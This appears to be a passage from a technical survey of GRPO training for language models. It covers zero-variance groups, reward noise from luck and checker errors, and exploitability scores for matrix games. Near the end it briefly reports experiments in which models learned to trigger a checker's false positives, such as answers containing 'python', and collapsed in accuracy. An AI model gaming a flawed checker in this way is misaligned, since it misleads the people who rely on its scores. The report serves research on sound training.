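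This helps explain why researchers have measured high rates of zero-variance groups. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged 16,882 steps of ordinary GRPO on the MATH problems with groups of eight, and 59 percent of the steps produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 54 percent early in training to 62 percent late. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that between 30 and 99 percent of the groups in each batch had zero variance in two other maths runs. They expect the share to be highest at the start of training, when the model fails nearly every problem, and near the end, when it can solve most of them.

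### When only the format varies

Many training programs add a small bonus for writing the answer in a format that the parser can read. If every strategy in a group loses, only this bonus can make their scores differ. Suppose seven of eight losing strategies get 0.2 for the correct format and one gets 0. GRPO gives the seven an advantage of about +0.38 and the other −2.65. A group with seven wins and one loss would get the same advantages, but here the update teaches only format. Once all eight losing strategies are correctly formatted, they all score 0.2, so their advantages are zero and learning stops.

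He, Lin and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about past conversations using stored excerpts. Their first score gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and up to 0.2 for format. They could fit only four answers per group on their single GPU. No answer matched exactly at any of several hundred steps, so the total score levelled off at 0.2.

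They then replaced exact matching with F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. By step 5 the average task score was 0.23, and scores varied enough within groups for the model to learn from them. But the eventual gains were small. F1 rose from 0.119 without training to 0.131 with the best training data on one benchmark, and from 0.141 to 0.155 on the other. F1 also gives credit for some wrong answers. For example, one trained model replied that about 33 days had passed when the correct answer was "24 days", which earns some credit for the word "days".

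There is some evidence against using format bonuses at all. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that they can hinder exploration and harm models that struggle with the format at first. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) scored only correctness, and its base model still learned the format quickly. Without the bonus, though, the model gets no signal unless some correctly formatted answers are also right. If a bonus is used, plotting the format score separately shows whether a rising total score comes from better formatting or better play. A bonus for legal moves can also make play look better than it is, and it is unnecessary if illegal moves are masked so that the model cannot choose them.

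### Underestimated wins on hard prompts

When a rare win does appear on a hard prompt, its group's mean is usually above the true success rate, so GRPO gives the win too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* works out the size of the error. Leaving out the all-win and all-loss groups, the average baseline is

$$\frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$ this comes to 0.149, three times the true rate. The error is zero at $p = 0.5$ and changes sign above it, so the occasional failure on an easy prompt gets too small a penalty.

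The bias comes entirely from leaving out the zero-variance groups. An all-loss group has a mean of 0, which is below the true rate. According to the paper, the errors cancel once these groups are included.

The paper's correction, HA-DW, compares a prompt's success rate with a running average of the model's recent success. On prompts harder than that average, it gives wins more weight and losses less. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 46.5 to 48.7 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6 to 52.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Correcting the bias may not explain these gains, since extra weight on hard problems could help for other reasons. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also gives more weight to prompts with low success rates, and finds the most benefit when training from scratch. HA-DW has no effect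 on a group with no wins, because its weights multiply advantages that are already zero.

### Which remedies add information

Some remedies for zero-variance groups add new information about the task, while others only prevent waste or damage. This difference matters most when the model never succeeds.

| Remedy | New information about the task | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | Only from the extra rollouts | Some chance of success |
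| Dynamic sampling | Only from the extra rollouts | Prompts that give mixed results |
| No KL term on zero-variance groups | None | Other groups that give mixed results |
| Artificial advantages for equal scores | None beyond "all right" or "all wrong" | Some chance of success |
| Graded scores | Yes, from the scorer | Partial credit that tracks real progress |
| SFT or hints first | Yes, from the examples | Someone who can already do the task |
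| Easier tasks first | Yes, from success on those tasks | Easier tasks that need the same skills |

Larger groups are the simplest remedy. A larger group is more likely to include a win, but only because it contains more games. With a 1 percent chance of winning each game, 64 games contain 0.64 wins on average, whether they form one group or eight.

DAPO's *dynamic sampling* discards zero-variance groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. It gave the largest single gain in DAPO's own experiments, but it can require many extra rollouts. At a 1 percent success rate, getting one mixed group of eight takes about 13 attempts, or 104 rollouts, and if the model can't solve any of the prompts, the sampling never ends. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared dynamic sampling with dropping zero-variance groups without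 replacing them, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Accuracy on MATH was 65.0 percent with plain GRPO, 67.1 with dropping and 68.3 with dynamic sampling, which used 1.8 times as many rollouts. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) objects that dynamic sampling discards the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

### Removing the pull towards the reference model

In *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, Tattersall (2026) tested whether the leftover KL term harms training. Tattersall trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply numbers of two to five digits, using groups of eight answers, each scored 1 or −1. In the ordinary GRPO run, 58.7 percent of the 11,840 prompts produced zero-variance groups. Accuracy on the harder problems fell to zero more than halfway through training, then recovered.

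Tattersall then set the KL coefficient to zero for those prompts only, and separately tried all of DAPO's changes. The table shows final accuracy in percent. Six-digit numbers never appeared in training, so the last row tests whether the method of multiplying also works on them.

| Problem | Before training | GRPO | No KL on zero-variance groups | DAPO | No KL, plus adaptive task choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
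| 3 × 3 digits | 30 | 91 | 96 | 93 | 94 |
| 4 × 4 digits | 0 | 72 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| 5 × 5 digits | 0 | 24 | 60 | 50 | 69 |
| 6 × 3 digits | 1 | 64 | 78 | 66 | 80 |

Dropping the KL term on zero-variance groups more than doubled accuracy on the hardest problems, and the mid-run crash did not recur. DAPO has no KL term and also beat plain GRPO, which is consistent with the KL term being harmful. But each column comes from a single run, and Tattersall did not test using a smaller KL coefficient on every prompt, which might have worked as well.

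DAPO's dynamic sampling worked badly on this task. Early in training, so few groups were mixed that filling a batch of 32 took too long for the model to learn much, so Tattersall had to reduce the batch to eight. In the earlier runs, updates from batches with only one or two mixed groups had been useful.

### Making advantages out of equal scores

Le and colleagues argue that a zero-variance group still contains a signal, because the model at least knows that all the answers were right or all were wrong. Their method, RL-ZVP, replaces the zero advantage of each token with

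$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha H_{i,t} & \text{if all answers are right,}\\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}) & \text{if all are wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward or penalty, and $H_{i,t}$ is the *entropy* at token $t$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Tokens with high entropy often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. RL-ZVP rewards these tokens most in correct answers and penalises them least in wrong ones, so that the model can try those branches again.

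RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 points on six maths benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. It also did better than dynamic sampling on most benchmarks, even when dynamic sampling had three to five times as many rollouts. On a set of 500 MATH problems, the larger model scored 83.0 percent with GRPO, 85.0 with dynamic sampling and 89.7 with RL-ZVP.

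Adaptive virtual sample policy optimisation (AVSPO), from He, Sun and colleagues, instead adds invented scores to a zero-variance group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. If eight strategies all score 0 and AVSPO adds six invented scores between 0 and 0.1, the mean rises to 0.025 and each real strategy gets an advantage of about −0.73. In a group of eight wins, adding six invented scores below 1 gives each win an advantage of about +0.73. The invented scores have no text attached, so the model learns nothing from them directly.

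AVSPO gives every strategy in the group the same advantage, so it doesn't favor a near miss over a hopeless attempt. Lowering the probability of everything the model samples also has little effect on average, because probabilities must add up to one and can't all fall, so the pushes cancel over many samples. If the model sometimes wins, they don't cancel completely, because the penalty applies only to all-loss groups, and some probability moves to winning outputs. If it never wins, the updates produce only random drift, plus a tendency towards longer outputs if the objective divides by length. Much the same applies to RL-ZVP, because a token's entropy depends only on the text before it. Both methods are therefore better suited to models that win occasionally than to models that never win.

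AVSPO raised average accuracy by about four to six points over GRPO in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, MATH accuracy rose from 58.6 to 67.2 percent. It reached 63.2 percent when only the all-wrong groups were treated and 60.8 percent when only the all-correct groups were. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, five of the six models scored higher before training than after AVSPO, one of them by 21 points. Either the training recipe was poor or the test handled trained and untrained models differently, and both possibilities make the gains over GRPO harder to interpret.

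The same paper's *advantage collapse rate* is easier to recommend. It is the share of groups in a batch whose scores have a standard deviation of practically zero, and it takes almost no computation. Across 245 training runs, the average rate over the first 100 steps explained 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy. The runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which also affect accuracy in other ways, so reducing the rate in a given run might not improve accuracy by as much as the correlation suggests. A high rate is still a useful warning, especially if all-win and all-loss groups are logged separately, because all-win groups need harder problems and all-loss groups need easier ones.

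### When the model never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a task where the model's success rate was zero. The model was given a list of connections and a target node, and had to find a path to that node through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. This partly resembles searching for a winning line in a game, since the model has to follow a branch, recognize that it is a dead end and go back.

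The model learned nothing with Dr. GRPO, as the algebra predicts. Three more elaborate methods also failed, including two meant to give graded scores to individual reasoning steps. One of these, VinePPO, samples completions from before and after each step to estimate how much the step changed the chance of success. When no completion succeeds, both estimates are zero, and so is the step's score. The other method uses a second model to estimate progress. Prakash and Buvanesh tried it with models that could already solve most of the graphs, so about half the steps or more got non-zero scores, but the trained model still solved none of the graphs and often filled its output with repeated characters. A graded score helps only if it comes from a source other than the model's own failures and suits the model being trained.

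The solution was to make half of the training set easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes. A model trained on this mixture with ordinary Dr. GRPO reached about 85 percent on the hard graphs. Two other kinds of easier graphs did not work. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer in the list without backtracking. Both models mastered the easy half of their training set but never solved the hard half.

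Tattersall's multiplication results fit this pattern. Before training, the model got none of the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 test problems right, but it learned to solve them from a training set that also contained shorter problems. The last column in the table of multiplication results comes from a sampler that more often picks the digit lengths whose groups are most evenly split between right and wrong answers. Each of the 16 length combinations keeps at least a 2 percent chance of being picked. As the model improved, the sampler moved from two-digit to five-digit problems without a fixed schedule.

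Supervised fine-tuning is the standard way to get a model past zero, since it gives the model successful examples to imitate before the model has produced any. None of these studies tests it directly. Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately ruled it out, and Tattersall avoided it by adding one short worked example to the prompt, which raised the starting accuracy enough for GRPO to begin. Hints work similarly. In *Stable-MM-R1*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write hints for image-based problems that their own model had failed in all 16 attempts. With the hints, their model solved about 30 percent of these problems some of the time.

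Changing how the model samples takes less compute, but the benefits are less certain. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes sampling more random on prompts that have stopped giving mixed results, and reports better maths scores. Hu and colleagues restart failed attempts from the partial answer the model wrote with the least uncertainty. Used alone, this raised accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered the chance of finding a correct answer in 16 tries by 1.2 points. Low uncertainty was only weakly related to whether a partial answer could lead to a correct one.

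### What carries over to games

Nearly all of these tests used mathematics, question answering or small puzzles. The proof and the probability formula apply to games unchanged, but the measured gains may not carry over. Games offer better versions of some remedies. An engine can grade a losing move by how much it worsened the position, which is more informative than counting shared words, and such scores have been tested directly in chess. Training can start from a position a few moves before a win instead of from a partial answer that only looks promising. Changing the opponent also changes the difficulty. Schmied and colleagues' untrained tic-tac-toe model did far worse against a strong search program, where most groups would be all losses, than against random moves. However, the star-graph results suggest that training against a weak opponent may reward habits that are useless against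 a strong one. Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched, though updates for the two roles can partly cancel.

Chance makes the collapse rate harder to interpret. Against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who chooses each move with probability 1/3, no strategy is better than another, so GRPO should not update the model. But if eight strategies play one round each, all eight results match only about 0.05 percent of the time, so almost every group produces a full-sized update based on luck. Keeping only groups with high score variance would not remove these updates.

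## What happens when scores are wrong or decided by luck

A score can be noisy because the checker makes mistakes or because the game involves chance. A checker might reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2". In poker, a sound strategy can lose to a lucky card even though the program records the result correctly. Luck doesn't consistently favour any strategy, so its effects average out over many games, though not within one small group. A checker's mistakes can systematically favour bad outputs, in which case the model learns those mistakes more thoroughly as it trains on more samples.

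### How much luck a group contains

Suppose one strategy wins 50 percent of its games and another wins 55 percent. If each plays once, the probability that only the better one wins is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, and the probability that only the weaker one wins is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. Their results differ half the time, and in those cases the better strategy is the winner only 0.275/0.5 = 55 percent of the time.

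More games help, but slowly. If each strategy plays $n$ games, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5 + 0.55\times 0.45}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4975}{n}}.$$

The true gap of 0.05 equals two standard errors when each strategy plays about 800 games, so testing a group of eight strategies at this precision would take 6,400 games. With 100 games each, the better strategy ties with or scores below the worse one about a quarter of the time.

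GRPO doesn't need this much certainty in every group. If the model keeps writing similar strategies, the lucky and unlucky updates partly cancel over training. But training still has to include many games in total, and each step has to be small enough that a run of bad luck can't change the policy much.

Luck also makes equally good strategies score differently. If eight of them each play one game with a 50 percent chance of winning, the formula for zero-variance groups implies that 99 percent of groups produce a non-zero update, although there is nothing to learn. In a group with four wins and four losses, each win gets an advantage of +1 and each loss gets −1, whether skill or luck decided the games.

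In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores came from luck in a simulated office, where a 2-billion-parameter model handled customer requests using software tools that failed at random. Sakib ran the model eight times under each of eight fixed patterns of failures. The *luck share*, the proportion of the variance in scores that depended on the pattern, was 33 to 38 percent before training and 44 to 53 percent after it. It may have risen simply because the trained model made fewer mistakes of its own.

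### Giving every rollout the same luck

Sakib's remedy was to give all eight rollouts in a group the same pattern of failures. In a card game, this would mean dealing every strategy the same cards. If $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ is the variance in a rollout's score due to the pattern and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ is the rest, the difference between two rollouts' scores has variance $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ with separate patterns and only $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ with a shared one.

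After training, the model succeeded on 66.8 percent of tasks with shared failures and 61.8 percent with separate ones. Shared failures gave better results in all three pairs of runs, but the method did not meet the criterion for faster learning that Sakib had registered in advance. In a second experiment, the tools worked but the checker rejected 10 percent of correct results at random, and sharing those errors made no clear difference.

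Sharing luck also has drawbacks. About 53 percent of the groups with shared tool failures had equal scores, compared with 13 percent of the other groups, presumably because some failure patterns were easy or hopeless for every rollout. In a two-action example from Sakib, sharing luck reduced the variance of the score differences by 9 percent but more than doubled the variance of the update.

When all the strategies in a group play the same deal, dividing by the standard deviation of their scores can make GRPO reinforce the worse ones. Suppose half the strategies are bold and half are cautious. The bold ones earn 1 chip more than the cautious ones on 90 percent of deals and 20 chips less on the other 10 percent, so they do worse by 1.1 chips per deal on average. But the division turns a gap of any size into advantages of +1 and −1, so GRPO reinforces bold play on 90 percent of deals. Without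 the division, the advantages would be proportional to the gap, and GRPO would favor cautious play on average.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this kind of distortion in models that predict probabilities. The score was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model reports the true probability. All rollouts in a group were scored against the same outcome. In a simulation, GRPO pushed predictions to 1 percent for events with a true probability below one half and to 99 percent for events above it. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239 when GRPO divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores and 0.002 when it didn't. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

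Accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, so a test that checked only whether the model picked the more likely outcome would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that forecasts events. With the division, the model's probabilities got steadily worse during training while its accuracy stayed about the same. A model that has to estimate odds before it bets would have the same weakness.

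### How checker errors weaken the update

When a checker scores answers 1 or 0, its *false-positive rate* $\rho^+$ is the chance that a wrong answer scores 1, and its *false-negative rate* $\rho^-$ is the chance that a right answer scores 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) works out how these errors affect the update if they are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right.

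A right answer then scores $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one scores $\rho^+$. The difference between them, which would be 1 with a perfect checker, is

$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the model's true success rate is $p$ and the scorer has a false positive rate of $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate of $\rho^-$, the average observed score is $\mu = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p$. The factor multiplying $p$, $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, is the *signal-retention factor*. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\rho^+$, so the average update in Dr. GRPO is the error-free update multiplied by the signal-retention factor. With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, 70 percent of the update remains.

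In GRPO, the errors also change the standard deviation, and the average update is multiplied by

$$(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

With the same error rates, a prompt that the model solves half the time keeps 70 percent of its update. A prompt it solves 5 percent of the time keeps only 45 percent, and one it solves 95 percent of the time keeps only 36 percent. False positives inflate the spread of scores on the hard prompt, so GRPO divides by too large a number. False negatives have the same effect on the easy prompt. False positives therefore do more damage than false negatives when wins are rare.

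If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the scores on average:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the observed score. In the example, an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0.

In GRPO, though, this correction has no effect. It shifts and stretches all the scores in a group equally, and GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with $\sqrt{Z}$, an estimate of what it would be with a perfect checker:

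$$Z = \operatorname{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)^2}.$$

The first term is the variance of the group's corrected scores, $\bar r$ is their mean, and the second term is the variance that the checker's errors added. In a small group, $Z$ can be negative, so the algorithm sets a small positive minimum for it.

On grade-school maths, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points with Dr. GRPO. The checkers were learned scoring models, and their error rates were estimated on a fifth of the training data. The largest gain, from 52.5 to 59.2 percent, was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose checker rejected 39 percent of right answers. With GRPO, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 76.5 to 79.1 percent with one checker and from 72.4 to 75.2 percent with another. On programming problems, where the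 checker accepted 53 percent of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

There is reason to treat these gains cautiously. GRPO with only the first correction reached 72.8 percent accuracy, compared with 76.5 percent for uncorrected GRPO. The paper's algebra shows that these two versions have the same advantages, so the gap is more likely to be chance variation between runs than evidence that both corrections are necessary, which is how the paper presents it. The gap is also larger than the gain from the full method, so that gain could be due to chance too.

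The other problem is that El Mansouri and colleagues used a single pair of error rates for all prompts. In Dr. GRPO, the correction then divides every advantage by the same constant, which has the same effect as taking larger steps with a weaker KL penalty. In one test with artificial errors, the corrected run reached 71.0 percent, while a run with perfect scores reached only 65.7 percent. Removing noise can't explain why the corrected run did better than the one with perfect scores, but a better step size or KL setting could.

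### When learning reverses

The retention factor can also be zero or negative. *Rate or Fate?* calls it $J$ and shows that its sign determines whether the model improves. In the simplest version of its analysis, if $w$ is the model's probability of answering a prompt wrongly, then with small steps and no KL penalty,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If $J$ is zero, the checker passes right and wrong answers equally often, and there is no average change. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers score better than right ones and eventually take over. The title refers to the prediction that, as long as $J$ is positive, errors change only the rate of learning and not where it ends.

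To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems, using a group of eight programs for each problem. They ran each program's tests and then flipped some of the results at random. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model scored about 12.8 percent.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Accuracy (%) |
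|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Accuracy barely changed at $J = 0$ and collapsed just below it, so the threshold is clear. In the two rows with $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula accounts for this because $\sigma$ differs between the two rows. At the model's starting accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives, so learning should start more than twice as fast in the first case.

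The experiment provides weaker evidence about final accuracy. Every noisy run finished below the run with perfect scores, but two passes through the data were too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. *Rate or Fate?* and El Mansouri and colleagues both prove that errors lower final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty, because the penalty's pull toward the reference model balances the weaker push from the scores sooner.

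### The dispute over robustness

The claim that noise does little harm draws heavily on *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned scores, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose by 21.4 points. Training on deliberately incorrect labels raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and training on correct labels raised it by 29.1.

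Random scores have $J = 0$, so these gains can't come from information in the scores. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems. When the experiment was repeated for that paper, random scores helped the Qwen model but did little for a Llama model or made it worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that the training data was contaminated, and finds that random scores with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

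Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that training with random scores can improve accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems, a gain that memorised answers can't fully explain. They compared two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random scores. When the earlier version had written those answers, the later version's accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and its best run went from 13.5 to 80 percent. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and never got above 9.5 percent.

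In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. Random updates seem to be able to bring out an ability the model already has if they happen to push in a helpful direction. This is not a reliable way to train, because the averages are much lower than the best runs.

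Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the result for incorrect labels. They used stronger models and manual checks to recheck the answers that *Spurious Rewards* had labelled incorrect, and found that 16.4 percent were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised an equivalent form. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining incorrect labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and no better than one trained only to put its answer in the right format.

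These errors are worse than random ones because they are consistent. If a problem's label is wrong, every right answer scores 0 and every answer matching the label scores 1, so $J$ is negative for that problem. The wrong labels were also the untrained model's own mistakes, which made them easy to reproduce. The average training score was 149 percent higher than with correct labels, so a rising score would have been misleading.

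Zhu and Kang also tested five modified algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and a correction given the true error rates. With half the labels wrong, none was consistently better than plain GRPO. Real errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 62 percent of a sample of 600 database questions, and models trained on the original sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected one.

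Their work doesn't overturn the result for random scores. They tested random labels, which left the model worse than before training. But a random number almost never matches a right answer, so using random labels is different from randomly giving half of all answers a score of 1.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that most of the disagreement among them disappears once errors are separated by type. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed or there is a KL penalty. When the checker accepts wrong answers in ways the model can't exploit, accuracy falls gradually or the damage is limited.

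The worst errors are false positives that the model can learn to trigger. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that the review describes, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a sound checker. Models also differ in how much random error they can tolerate. When Lv and colleagues flipped the scores on 40 percent of questions, one Qwen model still reached 72 percent on MATH-500, compared with 76 percent without flips, but a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were flipped. The review leaves open why models can improve when trained on random scores.

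### Game luck as a very weak checker

These studies mostly concern mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. So the algebra is safer to apply to games than the measured tolerances are.

The same formula applies to wins and losses. If a strategy that wins 55 percent of games counts as right and one that wins 50 percent counts as wrong, the false-negative rate is 0.45, the false-positive rate is 0.5, and $J$ is 0.05. Luck alone can't make $J$ negative, because the better strategy against a given opponent is by definition the one that wins more often. Training on wins and losses therefore favors the better strategy on average, but with a twentieth of the signal that a perfect judge of strategies would give. Flipping 40 percent of a perfect judge's scores at random would leave four times as much signal, with $J$ at 0.2. The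 correction from *Noise-corrected GRPO* would not reduce the number of games needed, because it would multiply the noise from luck by 20 along with the signal.

When strategies are equally good, $J$ is zero and only luck changes the policy. *Rate or Fate?* compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The drift is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so making groups four times as large halves it. A rock-paper-scissors model trained against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time could drift towards playing mostly Rock, and its scores would not correct this. A KL penalty would limit the drift.

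The finding about errors that a model can learn to trigger applies directly to games, where a parser bug, a type of position the engine misjudges or a weakness in a fixed opponent favours the same bad strategies every time. Many games, including hidden-role games such as Avalon, combine such errors with luck.

The results with random scores suggest training a second copy of the model on randomly assigned wins and losses, as a control for any of these games. If the second copy's play improves as much as the first's, the first copy's gains are not evidence that it learned anything from the game's results. Both kinds of training need several runs, because single runs with random scores vary so much.

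## Training on games whose answers can be checked exactly

For a small enough game, a program can calculate how good a written strategy is without playing the game, so the score doesn't depend on luck or the choice of opponent. Nie and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on such scores, using randomly generated payoff tables without names or stories.

### Scoring a strategy by its exploitability

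Call the players Row and Column, and let $A_{ij}$ be the amount that Row wins, and Column loses, when Row plays action $i$ and Column plays action $j$. The model writes a list of probabilities for each player, $p$ for Row and $q$ for Column. Against $q$, Row's action $i$ earns $(Aq)_i$ on average. Against $p$, Column's action $j$ costs Column $(p^\top A)_j$ on average. The exploitability of the pair is

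$$\text{Exploit}(A,p,q) = \Big[\max_i (Aq)_i - p^\top A q\Big] + \Big[p^\top A q - \min_j (p^\top A)_j\Big].$$

The first bracket is Row's possible gain and the second is Column's. The average payoff $p^\top A q$ cancels, so a program only has to find the largest entry of one list and the smallest entry of another.

Take the game

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both players choose each action half the time, Row earns 0.25 on average. Row could earn 0.5 by always playing the first action, and Column could hold Row to 0 by always playing the second. Each player could therefore gain 0.25, and the exploitability is 0.5. To get a score, Nie and colleagues divide by twice the range of the payoffs and subtract the result from 1:

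$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{Exploit}(A,p,q)}{2(\max A - \min A)}.$$

The payoffs here range from −1 to 2, so the divisor is 6.

| Row's probabilities | Column's probabilities | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |

This score gives full marks to any equilibrium when a game has several. Exploitability can't exceed the range of the payoffs, so even the worst valid answer scores 0.5, which makes the score's real range narrower than it looks.

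Nie and colleagues count a game as solved when the score is above 0.9, so a solution need only be approximate. The two players' possible gains from changing strategy can total almost a fifth of the payoff range. In the example game, playing both actions with equal probability counts as a solution, although the equilibrium probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

### Learning from solutions and learning from scores

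Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B using only *low-rank adapters*, small sets of added parameters that modify a model while its original parameters stay fixed. The adapters made up 0.65 percent of all the parameters.

One version learned by SFT from a standard solver's solutions. The other learned by GRPO from the score alone, with eight answers per game. Both trained for 2,000 steps on freshly generated 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games with whole-number payoffs. Each answer gave probabilities for both players, partly because a simple form of self-play would have cancelled the update.

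The table shows the percentage of 50 new games solved at each size, averaged over three training runs for SFT and GRPO. "Best of four" means the model answered four times and only the best answer counted.

| Method | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| SFT, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| SFT, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
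| GRPO, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| GRPO, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| Equal probabilities | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safest single action | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |

Both kinds of training also improved results on games larger than any in the training set. The untrained model's first answers solved none of the 5 × 5 games, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the best of four attempts. Showing the untrained model three solved examples lowered its result on 2 × 2 games from 34 to 10 percent. SFT also worked on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved 61 percent of the 5 × 5 games with four attempts.

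The gains look smaller next to the last row, which shows a rule that has each player always choose the action with the least bad worst case. The paper reports that both training methods beat this rule on 5 × 5 games, which is true of the best-of-four figures. But the rule gives only one answer, so it is fairer to compare it with the model's first answer. In that comparison, GRPO beats the rule only on 2 × 2 games, and SFT's lead on 5 × 5 games is five points, less than the sampling error for 50 games. The rule does well on small games partly because many of them have an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. With random payoffs, this is true of about two thirds of 2 × 2 games, compared with about 4 percent of 5 × 5 games.

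GRPO's results also varied widely between runs. Its three runs solved 58, 40 and 14 percent of the 5 × 5 games, so the best nearly matched SFT and the worst did only half as well as the safest-action rule. A larger test with 150 games gave similar results. SFT solved 63 percent and GRPO 42 percent, with standard deviations between runs of 1 and 18 points respectively, so a single GRPO run is not enough to compare the two methods.

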